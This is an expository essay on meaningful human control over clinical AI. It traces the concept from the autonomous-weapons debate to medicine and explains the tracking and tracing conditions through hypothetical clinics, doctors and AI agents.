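# Meaningful human control over clinical AI and the doctor-patient relationship

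## What clinical AI does and why human control became an issue

Meaningful human control is the demand that people, not software, stay in charge of important decisions and answer for them. Campaigners against autonomous weapons introduced the phrase in 2013. In about 2016, writers on medical ethics began to apply it to clinical AI, meaning software that learns from data and that doctors, hospitals or patients use in diagnosis, treatment, record-keeping or communication. Its meaning is still disputed. Medicine also raises a question that the weapons debate did not, because doctors both decide on treatment and discuss it with patients, and software can now take part in both.

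### What each kind of system leaves to the doctor

A decision support system gives a doctor a risk score, a finding or a recommendation and leaves the decision to the doctor. In image analysis, the simplest case, the software marks patterns in X-rays, photographs of the skin or scans of the retina, and the doctor works out what a mark means for this patient. A shadow on a chest X-ray, for example, may be an old scar that the patient's history explains. Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* that neither a mark nor the absence of one should settle a diagnosis. Mittelstadt (2021), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Doctor-Patient Relationship*, a study for the Council of Europe, noted that many image classifiers of the time could detect only one type of abnormality, so the radiologist had to find everything else.

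Other decision support systems work from the patient's record. Mittelstadt's examples include a tool at UCLA Health that identified primary-care patients at high risk of a hospital stay in the coming year, and an algorithm at Oregon Health and Science University that monitored inpatients for signs of sepsis. Both institutions classed these as operational tools, not as part of clinical care, though a sepsis alert surely affects which patient a doctor sees first. How much the doctor still decides depends on how the ward uses the system as well as on the software. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* distinguishes decision support from "effective decision influence", which a system has when its output shapes which options doctors consider or who counts as eligible for an operation. Output that is officially advisory can in practice determine the decision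 if doctors routinely defer to it or hospital procedure makes it hard to depart from.

Note-taking tools transcribe a consultation and summarise it as a medical note. Related tools draft replies to patients' messages. The doctor then only has to read, correct and sign the drafts. These tools can influence medical decisions, though they don't appear to make any, because the next doctor will rely on the note. If the summary leaves out the patient's remark that the pain wakes her at night, doctors will make later decisions without that information.

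Chatbots for patients answer questions, ask about symptoms and may advise whether to seek care. The doctor has no role during the exchange, although a clinician may read the transcript afterwards or take over when the software raises an alarm. Some chatbots are therefore also autonomous clinical AI, a term for any system whose output takes effect before a clinician has reviewed the case. Examples include a chatbot that tells a patient to stay at home and a program that clears a normal scan and sends the result straight to the patient.

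### The responsibility gap

Suppose a man of 58 comes to an emergency department short of breath. The doctor suspects a clot in the lung and enters his details into a decision support system, which rates his risk as low and recommends against a scan without giving reasons. The system has outperformed the doctors in the hospital's own audits, and eleven people are waiting. The doctor sends the man home, and he dies of a clot two days later.

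Responsibility for this death is hard to assign. The doctor could not have seen the error and had good reason to trust the system. Ignoring the system might also have been a fault, since Omeljančiuk and colleagues hold that a doctor who sets aside a tool of proven accuracy without justification fails a professional duty. The developers never met the patient and could not have predicted this output. The hospital bought a product that worked and checked that it did. Nobody can blame or punish the software. All these people contributed to the death, but perhaps none of them had both enough knowledge and enough control to deserve blame. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, a harm for which no person meets the usual conditions for being responsible.

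One may object that hospitals have always spread responsibility across teams, consultants and written protocols. Omeljančiuk and colleagues answer that AI is different because it is opaque. A consultant who gave bad advice can explain it, and colleagues can question the explanation, but when an opaque system sways a decision, nobody involved can reconstruct why. This is a good answer, but it applies only to systems that really are opaque. It also overlooks that the doctor could still describe how the system had performed on similar patients. Whether a good track record is enough to justify discharging a particular patient is disputed.

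A gap of this kind is more likely to leave doctors unfairly blamed by default than to let everyone escape blame because, as Omeljančiuk and colleagues report, most clinicians and patients think clinicians should remain accountable for AI's errors. Doctors would then keep the liability after losing much of the power to decide.

### From weapons to medicine

The same worry drove the campaign against autonomous weapons. *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, considered who could be held responsible if a robot killed someone unlawfully. It argued that holding the commander, the programmer or the manufacturer liable would be difficult and arguably unfair, and that punishing the robot would be impossible.

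The report also sorted robotic weapons by the human's role. With a human in the loop, the weapon fires only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it can select targets and fire by itself while an operator watches and can override it. With a human out of the loop, it does both without any human input. In a hospital, a doctor who must sign an order before it goes through is in the loop, and a nurse who watches a pump adjust its own doses and can stop it is on the loop. The categories don't cover what the person understands or checks. Human Rights Watch recognized this problem and counted some on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous because the supervision was so limited. One American system for shooting down incoming rockets and mortar shells gave its operator about half a second to veto.

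The phrase "meaningful human control" came a few months later, in *Killer Robots* (2013) by Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons law. A government minister had just assured parliament that weapons would "always be under human control". Article 36 replied that this promised very little, because somebody sets some parameters for even the most autonomous weapon. It called for meaningful human control over each individual attack, with three minimum requirements. The operator must have adequate information about the target, the surroundings and the weapon's likely effects. A person must start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result. Article 36 (2016) reduced the idea to two premises: a machine that applies force with no human control is unacceptable, and a human who presses a "fire" button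 on a computer's prompt, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not have substantive control. States had yet to define the threshold that "meaningful" marked, and Article 36 described the phrase as a space for negotiation.

By May 2014, meaningful human control was a major theme of United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, a paper for an American security think tank, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) warned that without a definition the term could become a pleasant-sounding catchphrase. They also warned against definitions that ask too much. One campaign group wanted commanders to have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area, but Horowitz and Scharre observed that people have lacked such awareness since at least the catapult. This second warning also applies to medicine. Doctors acted on laboratory results they could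 not personally verify long before clinical AI, so a standard of control that ruled out all such reliance would not identify what is new about AI.

States have not settled the question of human control over weapons. In a statement of 18 November, *Autonomous weapons* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross was still urging governments to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. A few days later, JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that American and Russian opposition had kept a UN conference from agreeing on a mandate for a treaty.

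Writers on health care adopted the phrase "meaningful human control" (MHC) before its meaning was settled. *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health* (Hille, Hummel and Braun, 2023) reviewed the literature up to September 2021 and found 42 health-related texts that used the phrase. The earliest dated from 2016, and more than 80% had appeared in 2019 or later. Of the 42, 28 gave it only one or two paragraphs, and many never explained what they meant by it. The review concluded that health care had no robust concept of meaningful human control. A companion blog post by the same authors, *Outgrowing the infancy*, warns of "MHC-washing", which, like greenwashing, means that a maker or hospital attaches the label to a product without changing anything.

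### Why a human in the loop was thought too little

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives three reasons why requiring a person's approval before a system acts is not enough to keep it under human control.

A person in the loop may lack information or options. Horowitz and Scharre imagine someone in a room who fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light bulb goes on, without knowing the target or the reason for firing. The doctor in the emergency department knew much more and could have ordered the scan anyway. But other people had already made choices that mattered at least as much, such as which patients' data to train the system on and how small a risk to call "low".

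Information and options do not help someone who cannot use them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention people who lack the psychological capacity to respond properly in the circumstances, and people who misjudge what the system can do. A doctor who does not know that a risk score came mostly from data on younger adults will trust it too much for a 90-year-old patient. Speed and volume make this worse. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* points to supervisors who must oversee systems working at a pace and scale far beyond human ability, and a radiologist with several hundred machine-read scans to approve in a morning is in a similar position. One likely result is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

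Finally, a person can have causal influence over an outcome without being fairly responsible for it. The doctor's signature sent the man home, and some forms of legal liability require little more than that, so a court might well award his family compensation. Criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that blaming someone without these conditions is unfair and hard to enforce in court. If they are right, a hospital cannot close a responsibility gap by naming someone to sign. Instead of relying on a person to give final approval, they propose two conditions on the whole arrangement, called tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the system's behaviour to change with the relevant human reasons, and tracing requires at least one person involved in its design or use to understand it and accept responsibility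 for it.

### What is different about medicine

These arguments carry over to hospitals fairly well, but the setting differs in ways that change what control is for.

Unlike the target of an attack, a patient takes part in the decision. A patient may have good reasons to refuse the treatment with the best odds of survival, so a doctor who has completely mastered the software could still use it to pursue the wrong goal. For this reason, Hille and colleagues treat individual preferences as fundamental in medicine. Patients were less prominent in the literature they reviewed, where passages named clinicians as the people in control 25 times and patients five times.

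Human control over clinical AI can harm patients when it delays or prevents treatment. A commander who cannot control a weapon can often hold fire, which keeps civilians safer, but a doctor who waits until she understands a system's output may lose the patient. Hille and colleagues cite work on surgical robots by Ficuciello and co-authors, who accept that surgeons may have to give up meaningful human control in some emergencies for the patient's good.

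Medicine already has professional duties, rules on consent and liability, and a high standard of evidence for acting. Hille and colleagues point out that these set a minimum of control that patients, relatives and staff can claim as a right. The difference from war is one of degree, since soldiers have the laws of armed conflict. But the duties that bind doctors may not bind the people who build the software. The Oviedo Convention, the Council of Europe's 1997 treaty on human rights and biomedicine, requires health professionals to meet professional standards, and Mittelstadt found it unclear whether developers and manufacturers would have to meet the same ones.

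### From paternalism to shared decision-making

The question of how large a part patients should play in decisions about their care is older than AI. Mittelstadt sets out four models of the doctor-patient relationship that Emanuel and Emanuel described in 1992. The case of a man with slow-growing prostate cancer can illustrate them. A paternalistic doctor judges that surgery is best and asks him to agree. An informative doctor gives him the facts about surgery and watchful waiting, and carries out whichever he picks. An interpretive doctor helps him work out what he cares about, such as how he weighs the risk of incontinence against living with an untreated tumour. A deliberative doctor does this too, then says what she thinks he should do and tries to persuade him, but he still decides.

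Medical ethics has moved away from the paternalistic model as patient autonomy has gained weight, and professional standards now include shared decision-making. Doctor and patient choose together, with the doctor contributing the medical evidence and the patient his values and circumstances. This requires more of the doctor than giving the patient the figures, but it doesn't settle how hard she may argue for a particular choice. Mittelstadt thinks the deliberative model may conflict with the Oviedo Convention, whose explanatory report says that consent must be free of pressure from anyone.

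### Control over the decision and conduct of the conversation

People in the weapons debate soon dropped Article 36's words "over individual attacks" and spoke of meaningful human control without saying what humans should control. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, urged them to specify it. Writers on medicine need to do the same, because the phrase covers two different claims. It can mean that a human must control the decision, or that a human must conduct the conversation in which the patient hears the options, says what matters to him and perhaps learns that he is dying.

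Omeljančiuk and colleagues argue that clinicians should keep authority over what the software recommends and that dialogue between clinician and patient should remain the foundation of decisions. Either claim could be true without the other. A doctor might weigh a case carefully, settle on chemotherapy with the patient's agreement, and leave a chatbot to answer his questions that evening. Another doctor might sit with a patient for an hour, attentive and kind, explaining a treatment plan that software produced and that the hospital will not let her change. The claims also rest on different grounds. The responsibility gap is a reason for human control over the decision to operate, but it has little bearing on who should explain the side effects. The claims are connected in shared decision-making, where the patient's values reach the decision through the conversation, so control over the conversation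 gives some control over the decision.

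## Tracking and tracing: the philosophical account of control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven derived tracking and tracing from a philosophical theory of when people are responsible for their everyday actions. Their account concerns control over decisions and leaves open who should talk to the patient. It implies that a system can be under meaningful human control even if no human looks at individual cases, and that human approval of every case does not guarantee such control.

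### Guidance control

The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published the theory in 1998. It is a form of compatibilism, the view that people can be responsible for what they do even if every action has a causal explanation. Fischer and Ravizza hold that a person is responsible for an action if she has "guidance control" over it, which means that the mechanism that led to the action responds to reasons and is her own.

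A mechanism responds to reasons if, in a sufficiently broad range of situations, it would recognise a strong reason to act differently and act on it. Suppose a man with agoraphobia sees someone in the street who needs help. He thinks he ought to go down, but he can't make himself leave the flat. His phobia would keep him indoors however good the reasons for going out, so he lacks guidance control and most people would excuse him. For the same reason, Fischer and Ravizza excuse people who act under threat or because of drug addiction or a brain lesion.

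The mechanism is a person's own if she has taken responsibility for it. This means she believes, on good evidence, that her decisions affect the world and that other people may judge her for those effects. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin knows that he has chosen a random method, so he cannot blame the coin. A victim of brainwashing may respond to reasons quite well, but the mechanism belongs to whoever did the brainwashing.

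Fischer and Ravizza were thinking of mechanisms inside one person's head. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that some philosophers and cognitive scientists think the mind extends into the tools people use, and they propose to treat software as part of the mechanism through which people act. On this view, humans must control the whole arrangement of people, machines and rules. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio (2026), in *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI*, apply this to medicine and distribute control among the developers, the doctors who use the software, the managers who decide how doctors must use it, and the patients who supply the data.

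The account uses a compatibilist theory of responsibility, which can allow that people remain responsible for some decisions they delegate to machines. This is because the theory does not require a special human power to act free of outside causes. Some philosophers think responsibility does depend on such a power, and on their view it might be that no one is responsible for a decision handed to a machine.

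### Tracking

Tracking extends the requirement that a mechanism respond to reasons. A system meets this condition if it demonstrably and verifiably responds to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software and equipment separate a person from the final effect. "Reasons" here includes intentions, plans, values and norms.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow the word from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. In their illustration, a television viewer leaves the room during a Wimbledon final between Federer and Nadal. Rain stops play, and the broadcaster switches to last year's final between the same two players. The viewer returns, sees Federer serving for the match, turns off the television and concludes that Federer has won. Later that day Federer does win. The viewer's belief was true and he had good grounds for it, but he didn't know that Federer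 would win, because he would have believed the same if Federer had lost. Knowledge, for Nozick, requires a belief that would have been different if the facts had been different. For software that examines photographs of the retina, the corresponding requirements are:

- if the disease were present, the software would report it;
- if the disease were absent, the software would not report it.

Both must hold across a wide variety of circumstances, including new ones, so a good score on past cases is not enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies. It did well on new pictures, but it had learned to detect snow, which appeared behind most of the wolves, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Retinal software could go wrong in the same way if most of the diseased eyes in its training data had been photographed with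 one hospital's camera. A system that works with probabilities need not be perfect to pass, as long as people set a reasonable threshold of reliability for the purpose.

Tracking requires a system to respond both to the facts and to the reasons of the relevant people, so that its behaviour would change if those reasons changed. If software found every diseased eye but nobody could adjust it when a clinic decided to refer milder cases, it would track the facts but not the clinic's reasons.

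### Tracing

Theorists of responsibility use the idea of tracing to explain why a drunk driver is to blame for a crash. He was unfit to control the car when it crashed, but his responsibility traces back to his earlier decision to drink when he knew he would be driving. When many people and a machine are involved, responsibility may trace back to someone else.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require at least one person involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately judge them for those effects because of their role.

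Tracing requires at least one person who both understands the system's limits and accepts responsibility for its use. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody intends any misuse, and each group meets one requirement, but tracing fails because no one meets both. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven see a responsibility gap here.

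The phrase "in a position to understand" seems to cover even a doctor who could have read the manual but never did. Elsewhere in the same paper, the two philosophers ask for more. They say that a weapon may be outside meaningful human control if its commanders do not feel that its actions are theirs, and that tracing should ensure there are people able and motivated to prevent harm. The stricter reading suits their purpose better, because a manual cannot help a doctor prevent harm if she has not read it.

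Either condition can hold without the other. A sepsis alarm can meet the tracking condition by responding to all the right signs, yet fail the tracing condition because its engineers assume that the ward is responsible for it and the ward's doctors overestimate what it can do. If a manager knowingly let a random-number generator decide which emergency patients to treat first, tracing would be met, because the manager would fully understand the device and have to answer for its use. Tracking would fail because the device would not respond to anything about the patients.

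Meeting both conditions does not make a system good. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. The weapon's behavior matches her reasons, she understands it, and she is guilty of a deliberate unlawful attack. By the same test, an insurer that set retinal software to ignore mild disease to reduce the number of referrals it pays for would be in control of the software and to blame.

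### A screening test that no doctor reads

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina and eventually cause blindness, so people with diabetes need regular eye checks. In a hypothetical clinic, a nurse photographs a patient's retinas and autonomous clinical AI classifies the pictures on the spot, without a doctor looking at them. If the AI detects disease above a certain severity, it refers the patient to an eye specialist. Otherwise it tells her to come back in a year.

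Several parties have reasons that bear on how this software should behave. The patient wants to keep her sight, the specialist wants to avoid being sent many healthy people, the health service wants to reach patients who never see a specialist, and the maker wants to sell the product. Whoever sets the severity at which the software refers a patient decides how much weight each party's reasons get. The arrangement tracks the clinic's reasons if the clinic can have the setting changed when a new treatment makes early detection more valuable, but it tracks the maker's reasons if only the maker can change the setting and does so for commercial reasons.

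The software tracks individual patients' reasons less well. A woman who has already lost the sight of one eye has an unusually strong reason to avoid a missed diagnosis, but the software applies the same setting to her as to everyone else. On the 2018 account this needn't count against it, because a system may fail to track some people's reasons if it sufficiently tracks the relevant reasons of others, such as designers or lawmakers. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio set a higher standard, under which the system should ideally respond to all the relevant people, including patients. The clinic could meet this standard without changing the software by sending every patient with only one good eye straight to the specialist. Similarly, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven recommend separate lanes for self-driving cars that cannot cope safely with cyclists.

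The nurse knows how to work the camera but may know little about how often the software is wrong. The engineers know that, but may assume that the clinic will keep unsuitable patients away from it. If the clinic's managers believe that the software suits everyone, nobody understands both the software's limits and how the clinic uses it, so tracing fails, as it did with the programmers and commanders. A medical director would satisfy tracing if she has studied the trial results, decides which patients may use the test, has a sample of negative results checked each month and knows that she will have to answer for missed disease. She would satisfy it even if she never sees a particular patient's photographs. The clinic's screening would then be under meaningful human control, provided the software tracks the relevant reasons.

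The maker might also promise to accept liability for missed disease. It would then compensate a patient who lost her sight, and the clinic would not have to pay for an error it could not have detected. The promise may also help with tracing, since a company that pays for errors has a motive to look for them, and its staff can hardly think that the clinic alone is responsible. But the promise cannot satisfy tracing by itself, because a company could insure itself against claims without any employee knowing how the software performs in that clinic. The promise also does not improve tracking, because the software classifies a photograph in the same way whoever pays for the mistakes.

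A second clinic uses the same software but requires a doctor to sign every result. She signs two hundred in ten minutes without opening a photograph. She is a human in the loop, since no result takes effect without her, but she would have signed whatever the photographs showed. Her signature therefore does nothing to make the results respond to anyone's reasons. If she also overestimates the software, while the engineers and managers rely on her to catch its errors, no one meets the tracing condition.

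If the second clinic had a medical director as careful as the first clinic's, its screening would also be under control. The doctor's signature would be useless, but it would not take control away. The danger is that everyone else becomes less careful because a doctor has signed. On this account, having a human at each decision is neither necessary nor sufficient for meaningful control.

The signing doctor may still be to blame. If she knew she was approving results blindly and could have refused, she resembles the man who tosses a coin, and her responsibility for a missed case traces back to her decision to work that way. A hospital that gave her ten minutes for two hundred results would share that responsibility.

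### Whose reasons, and which ones

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concede that tracking is not morally neutral. Deciding which reasons are relevant requires a view on which values the system should serve, so two people can accept the whole account and still disagree about whether a device satisfies it. The account is also limited because it does not establish how many unnecessary referrals are worth accepting to save one person's sight. It does require the clinic to say whose interests it weighed and to show that the software reflects them, which a rule requiring only a signature does not.

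Veluwenkamp (2022) found a further ambiguity in the idea of tracking reasons. A motivating reason is the consideration on which someone acts, and a normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. In his example, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain. If it stays dry, she had a motivating reason but no normative one. Earlier writers had mostly described the reasons that a system should track as intentions and plans, which are close to motivating reasons. Veluwenkamp argues that they should be normative, because the theories of responsibility behind the account excuse people who act on manipulated beliefs and desires. These people still have motivating reasons, but they are excused because they no longer recognise good reasons.

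On his reading, the insurer's software would seem to be out of control because it ignores good reasons to refer patients, yet the insurer controls it very well. Atay Kozlovski raises another difficulty in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*. A gambling addict tells his self-driving car to take him to a casino so he can bet his child's college fund. He has no good reason to go, but it seems wrong for the car to refuse. Medicine has many such cases. A competent patient may decline treatment for a poor reason, and a system that tracked only good reasons might override him.

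One remedy is to limit which reasons the system should respond to. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2023), in *Meaningful human control*, propose that designers define a "moral operational design domain". Engineers already specify the conditions in which a self-driving car may operate, such as certain roads or weather, and a moral domain would add moral limits. Kozlovski explains that designers could forbid a car to cross lawns and stop it from judging its passenger's destination. In the eye clinic, designers could confine the software to detecting disease and leave the patient to decide what to do about the result.

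Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio rank reasons by their distance from the action. A driver's intention to steer right is a proximal reason, and her plan to get home safely is a more distal one. They suggest a simple rule under which the car acts on a proximal reason only if that reason does not conflict with a more distal one. Lucy, the driver in their example, takes the wheel because she feels like driving, and the car lets her. When she fails to slow down for an obstruction, the car takes back control. The rule works well for Lucy but would be dangerous on a ward, because it would put the treatment plan a patient agreed to last month, a distal reason, ahead of his refusal this morning, a proximal one. His refusal should prevail.

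Kozlovski's main objection is that reasons often fail to settle a choice. Two patients may need the same donated organ, with good reasons in favour of each, and neither choice may be better even though the two are not exactly equal. A program could give every reason a number and add them up, but the result would be more precise than the reasons justify. Some theorists want AI systems to make no recommendation in such cases. Kozlovski replies that this could make the systems much less useful if such cases are common, as he thinks they are. He leaves the problem open. It also arises in the eye clinic, where reasonable people could choose different referral thresholds and no calculation would prove one of them right.

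Normative reasons also make it harder to say who is responsible. The fact that a woman will go blind without treatment seems to be a reason for anyone to help her. If a system responds to a reason that everyone shares, its response does not show whose system it is. Veluwenkamp concludes that the account is incompatible with moral theories on which everyone shares all reasons, including many versions of consequentialism.

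In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) answer that many of people's reasons come from the roles they occupy. Anyone may have a reason to protect the woman's sight, but the medical director has it as head of the clinic that screens her. Baum and colleagues accept that their answer covers only cases where someone occupies such a role and the system tracks that person's reasons. The answer should therefore work better for doctors, whose duties are well defined, than for software developers, whose duties to patients Mittelstadt found unclear.

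### Design properties and measurement

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also tried to make the account usable by engineers. They turned tracking and tracing into four properties that designers can aim for:

- People define the moral operational design domain explicitly and have ways to keep the system within it. The eye clinic would list the patients whom it must not screen by software.
- Humans and the system have compatible representations of each other, of their surroundings and of that domain. The nurse would know, for example, that "no disease found" refers to diabetic damage and does not rule out glaucoma.
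- Humans have enough ability and authority to control the outcome. Someone at the clinic could suspend the software the same day if it began to miss disease.
- There is an explicit link from the system's actions to at least one human who is aware of being responsible.

Checking whether a working system has these properties is harder. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* describes tracking as a matter of degree, and nobody has fixed the degree at which control becomes meaningful. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier evaluations relied on crash analyses or on interviews designed for other purposes.

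They tested a more direct method on 24 drivers in a simulator. The drivers overtook other vehicles on a country road with help from automated steering. In every assisted run, the steering failed without warning and the car headed for a motorcyclist, so it would crash unless the driver intervened. In some runs the driver and the software both acted on the wheel all the time, while in others the software gave way when the driver applied enough force. After each run, the drivers rated how far they had felt in control and responsible, and how far they had felt that they and the car understood each other.

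As the researchers expected, the more a driver's steering had conflicted with the software's, the less the driver felt that the car understood them. But drivers who reacted more slowly to the failure rated their control higher, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. George and colleagues present the findings as preliminary evidence about the method, because there were so few drivers, all aged between 23 and 36 and recruited around one Dutch university. If doctors showed the same pattern, a hospital could not establish that they were in control by asking them whether they felt in control.

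### Responsibility far from the bedside

Tracing requires only one suitable person, and that person may be an engineer who has never met a patient. Many doctors would object to this. For *Many roads lead to Rome*, Van Cauwenberge, Van Biesen and colleagues (2022) interviewed 24 doctors at Ghent University Hospital about imaginary decision support systems. Many were willing to hand over tasks but wanted final responsibility to stay with the doctor. Their reasons differed. Some just wanted to remain in charge, and one said, "I always want to do what I want." Others cited their professional autonomy. Still others thought that a doctor must know what is going on, and would follow the system if it gave them enough information. Only this last reason has much to do with tracing, which does not protect anyone's wish to be in charge.

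Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven still assign some responsibility to the people operating a system. Pilots normally defer to an aircraft's automatic collision-avoidance system in a split-second emergency, but they must check beforehand, or have others check, that the equipment will allow them to do their duty. If a pilot neglects this and later cannot avoid an accident, his responsibility traces back to the neglected check. Designers have a duty to make such checks reasonably easy. A hospital has little chance of carrying them out if a software maker will not disclose its product's error rates.

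Pozzi and Santoni de Sio say that at least one person must satisfy tracing, and that more would be better. They add that a doctor who loses control may also lose the ability to justify her decisions to patients and to live up to her own professional standards. A distant engineer can take the blame for a missed diagnosis but can't restore either ability. Their paper is mainly about tracking, which they argue fails when injustice prevents patients' and clinicians' knowledge from influencing the system.

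Kozlovski notes that the account is deliberately vague about how much the responsible person must understand. It might be enough to know how a system usually behaves, or the person might need to know its inner logic. If a system recommends patient A for an organ and cites A's age, the doctor still can't explain to patient B why B's claims counted for less unless she knows how the system weighed the considerations against each other. The medical director of the eye clinic needs to understand less to decide whether to use the software, because she can get most of the information she needs from error rates for patients like hers. But she can't learn from those rates why the software missed the disease in a particular eye. In a later book that Kozlovski quotes, Santoni de Sio himself holds that explainable algorithms are neither necessary nor sufficient for closing responsibility gaps.

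### One term, several meanings

Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, cite Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven as the source of meaningful human control but describe its main principle as humans having the final say, not as tracking and tracing. For high-risk uses, they would allow AI only as a support tool, with humans making the final decision. If diabetic eye screening counts as high-risk, their standard rules out the first clinic, where no doctor reads the pictures, whereas tracking and tracing permit it. The second clinic, where the doctor signs without looking, comes closer to formally meeting their rule, although they too require human choices to truly shape the outcome. Liu and Xu also report the work of Scott Robbins, who analyses "meaningful", "human" and "control" separately and takes "meaningful" to mean whatever people need to regulate a machine and accept moral accountability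 for it.

The disagreement is partly about the purpose of control, which Jovana Davidovic discusses in *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI* (2023). Hille and colleagues looked for stated purposes in 168 passages from the health literature and found none in 124. Among the rest, 23 mentioned keeping AI in line with ethical or legal norms and 22 mentioned assigning responsibility. Different purposes can require different measures. A clinic that mainly wants fewer missed diagnoses might do best to remove a doctor who overrules accurate software, but it might keep her if it mainly wants someone to answer for each result. Baum and colleagues prefer to speak of closing a "control gap", by which they mean building systems whose risks are morally acceptable, rather than finding someone to blame.

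The conditions have also changed as they have moved into new fields. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) adapts them to scientific research, where tracing means understanding how a system behaves by the standards of a discipline. The requirement that someone expect to be judged for the system's effects, central to the original version, is no longer prominent.

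### Control set in advance

If people can control a system without watching each decision, they must do so largely beforehand. Baum and colleagues work out what this would involve for AI agents, software that plans and carries out many steps by itself. They imagine a professor whose agent answers her mail and arranges her meetings. Each refusal of a student's request has a good local reason, such as a full slot. But over a week, the agent turns away mostly students, because they tend to ask at short notice, and the professor would never have agreed to this pattern. No single refusal would have alerted her to it, and approving every message would defeat the point of having an agent.

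Baum and colleagues propose that the professor write down in advance what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, which values should guide it in unclear cases and when it must hand a matter back to her. She would then review what it has done over a period and revise her instructions. Since the agent's behaviour should change when the instructions do, they regard this as a way to make it track her more distal reasons.

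The eye clinic could develop the same kind of problem, although its software is much simpler. Suppose the software rejects blurred photographs, and cataracts blur the photographs of many older patients. After a year, a large share of the clinic's oldest patients have had no screening, even though every rejection was correct. A doctor who checked results one at a time could easily miss this. A medical director who reviewed the year's figures by age would find it and could have those patients examined by a specialist.

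Baum and colleagues also argue that when harm occurs, the person who sets the terms must explain and justify her instructions and checks to others. She owes this even if she did nothing wrong and could not have foreseen the particular harm, because she had the opportunity to take precautions. They call this strict moral answerability and distinguish it from blame, which would need further grounds. It also differs from the maker's liability, since a company can pay compensation without explaining anything. They do not count perfunctory instruction and review as oversight, and they conclude that people should put off using a high-risk agent that cannot be genuinely overseen.

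## Specifying control for a clinical decision

A general practitioner sees a 79-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that lets clots form in the heart and travel to the brain. The practice's decision support system recommends a blood thinner, which would lower her risk of stroke but raise her risk of serious bleeding. The woman lives alone and is afraid of bleeding. The practice's only written rule about the software is that the doctor remains in control. The doctor can't tell from this rule whether she needs a reason to ignore the recommendation. If the woman later has a stroke, the rule won't help anyone work out what went wrong.

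A usable specification would state who has control, what they control, when they exercise it, what information they have and who checks afterwards. Each item involves a choice. For example, a person might control this one prescription, the level of risk at which the software recommends the drug, or the decision to use the software at all. Tracking and tracing help to judge the answers. Under tracking, the woman's reasons should be able to change the outcome, and under tracing, someone who understands the software should accept responsibility for its use. But a practice can't work out who should do what from these two conditions alone.

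### What the health literature leaves open

Writers on health care have rarely supplied these details. To find the 42 texts for their review, Hille and colleagues searched five databases for work in English or German that combined "meaningful human control" with words such as "health" or "clinic", which returned 583 records. They also checked 84 documents from an earlier review of AI ethics guidelines. They then sorted all 168 passages that dealt with the concept under nine headings, such as who exercises control, when, and who evaluates it.

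Under every heading, at least 103 of the 168 passages did not specify an answer, and 146 did not specify when control takes place. Passages that named someone in control usually named a clinician and seldom a patient. They named designers as people in control only four times, but as people who make control possible for others 19 times. The only evaluators the review reports are government authorities, mentioned twice. Tracking and tracing, which the reviewers found to be the generally accepted conditions, came up in just eight of the 42 texts.

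The search found only texts that used the exact phrase, so these counts leave out any that described control carefully in other words.

Hille and colleagues propose organising the missing detail into three strands. Enabling control means settling its purpose and creating the conditions for it, which is work for designers, lawmakers and researchers, among others. Exercising control means acting on the system or monitoring it while it is in use. Evaluating control means finding out whether people had it and whether it served its purpose. Evaluators should share their findings with everyone else involved, so the strands are not stages to complete in order. If an evaluator found that the practice's doctors accept every recommendation within seconds, the practice might lengthen appointments or change what appears on the screen.

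The review also warns of a "labelling gap", where people treat the label "meaningful human control" as if it justified using a system. A practice could understand its software thoroughly, be free to overrule it and know that it performs badly for patients over 75. The practice would have control, but using the software for the woman of 79 would still be wrong. Specifying control therefore can't replace a judgement about whether to use the system.

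### Control that changes with the machine

The right form of control depends on how much the machine does by itself. Fanny Ficuciello and her co-authors described this for surgical robots in a 2019 paper that Hille and colleagues quote at length. The surgeon directs every movement of a robot that has no autonomy. If the robot can plan for itself, she monitors it and selects one of the strategies it has generated. She then exercises her control before the movement, and that control is narrower than it looks because she can only choose from what the robot offers.

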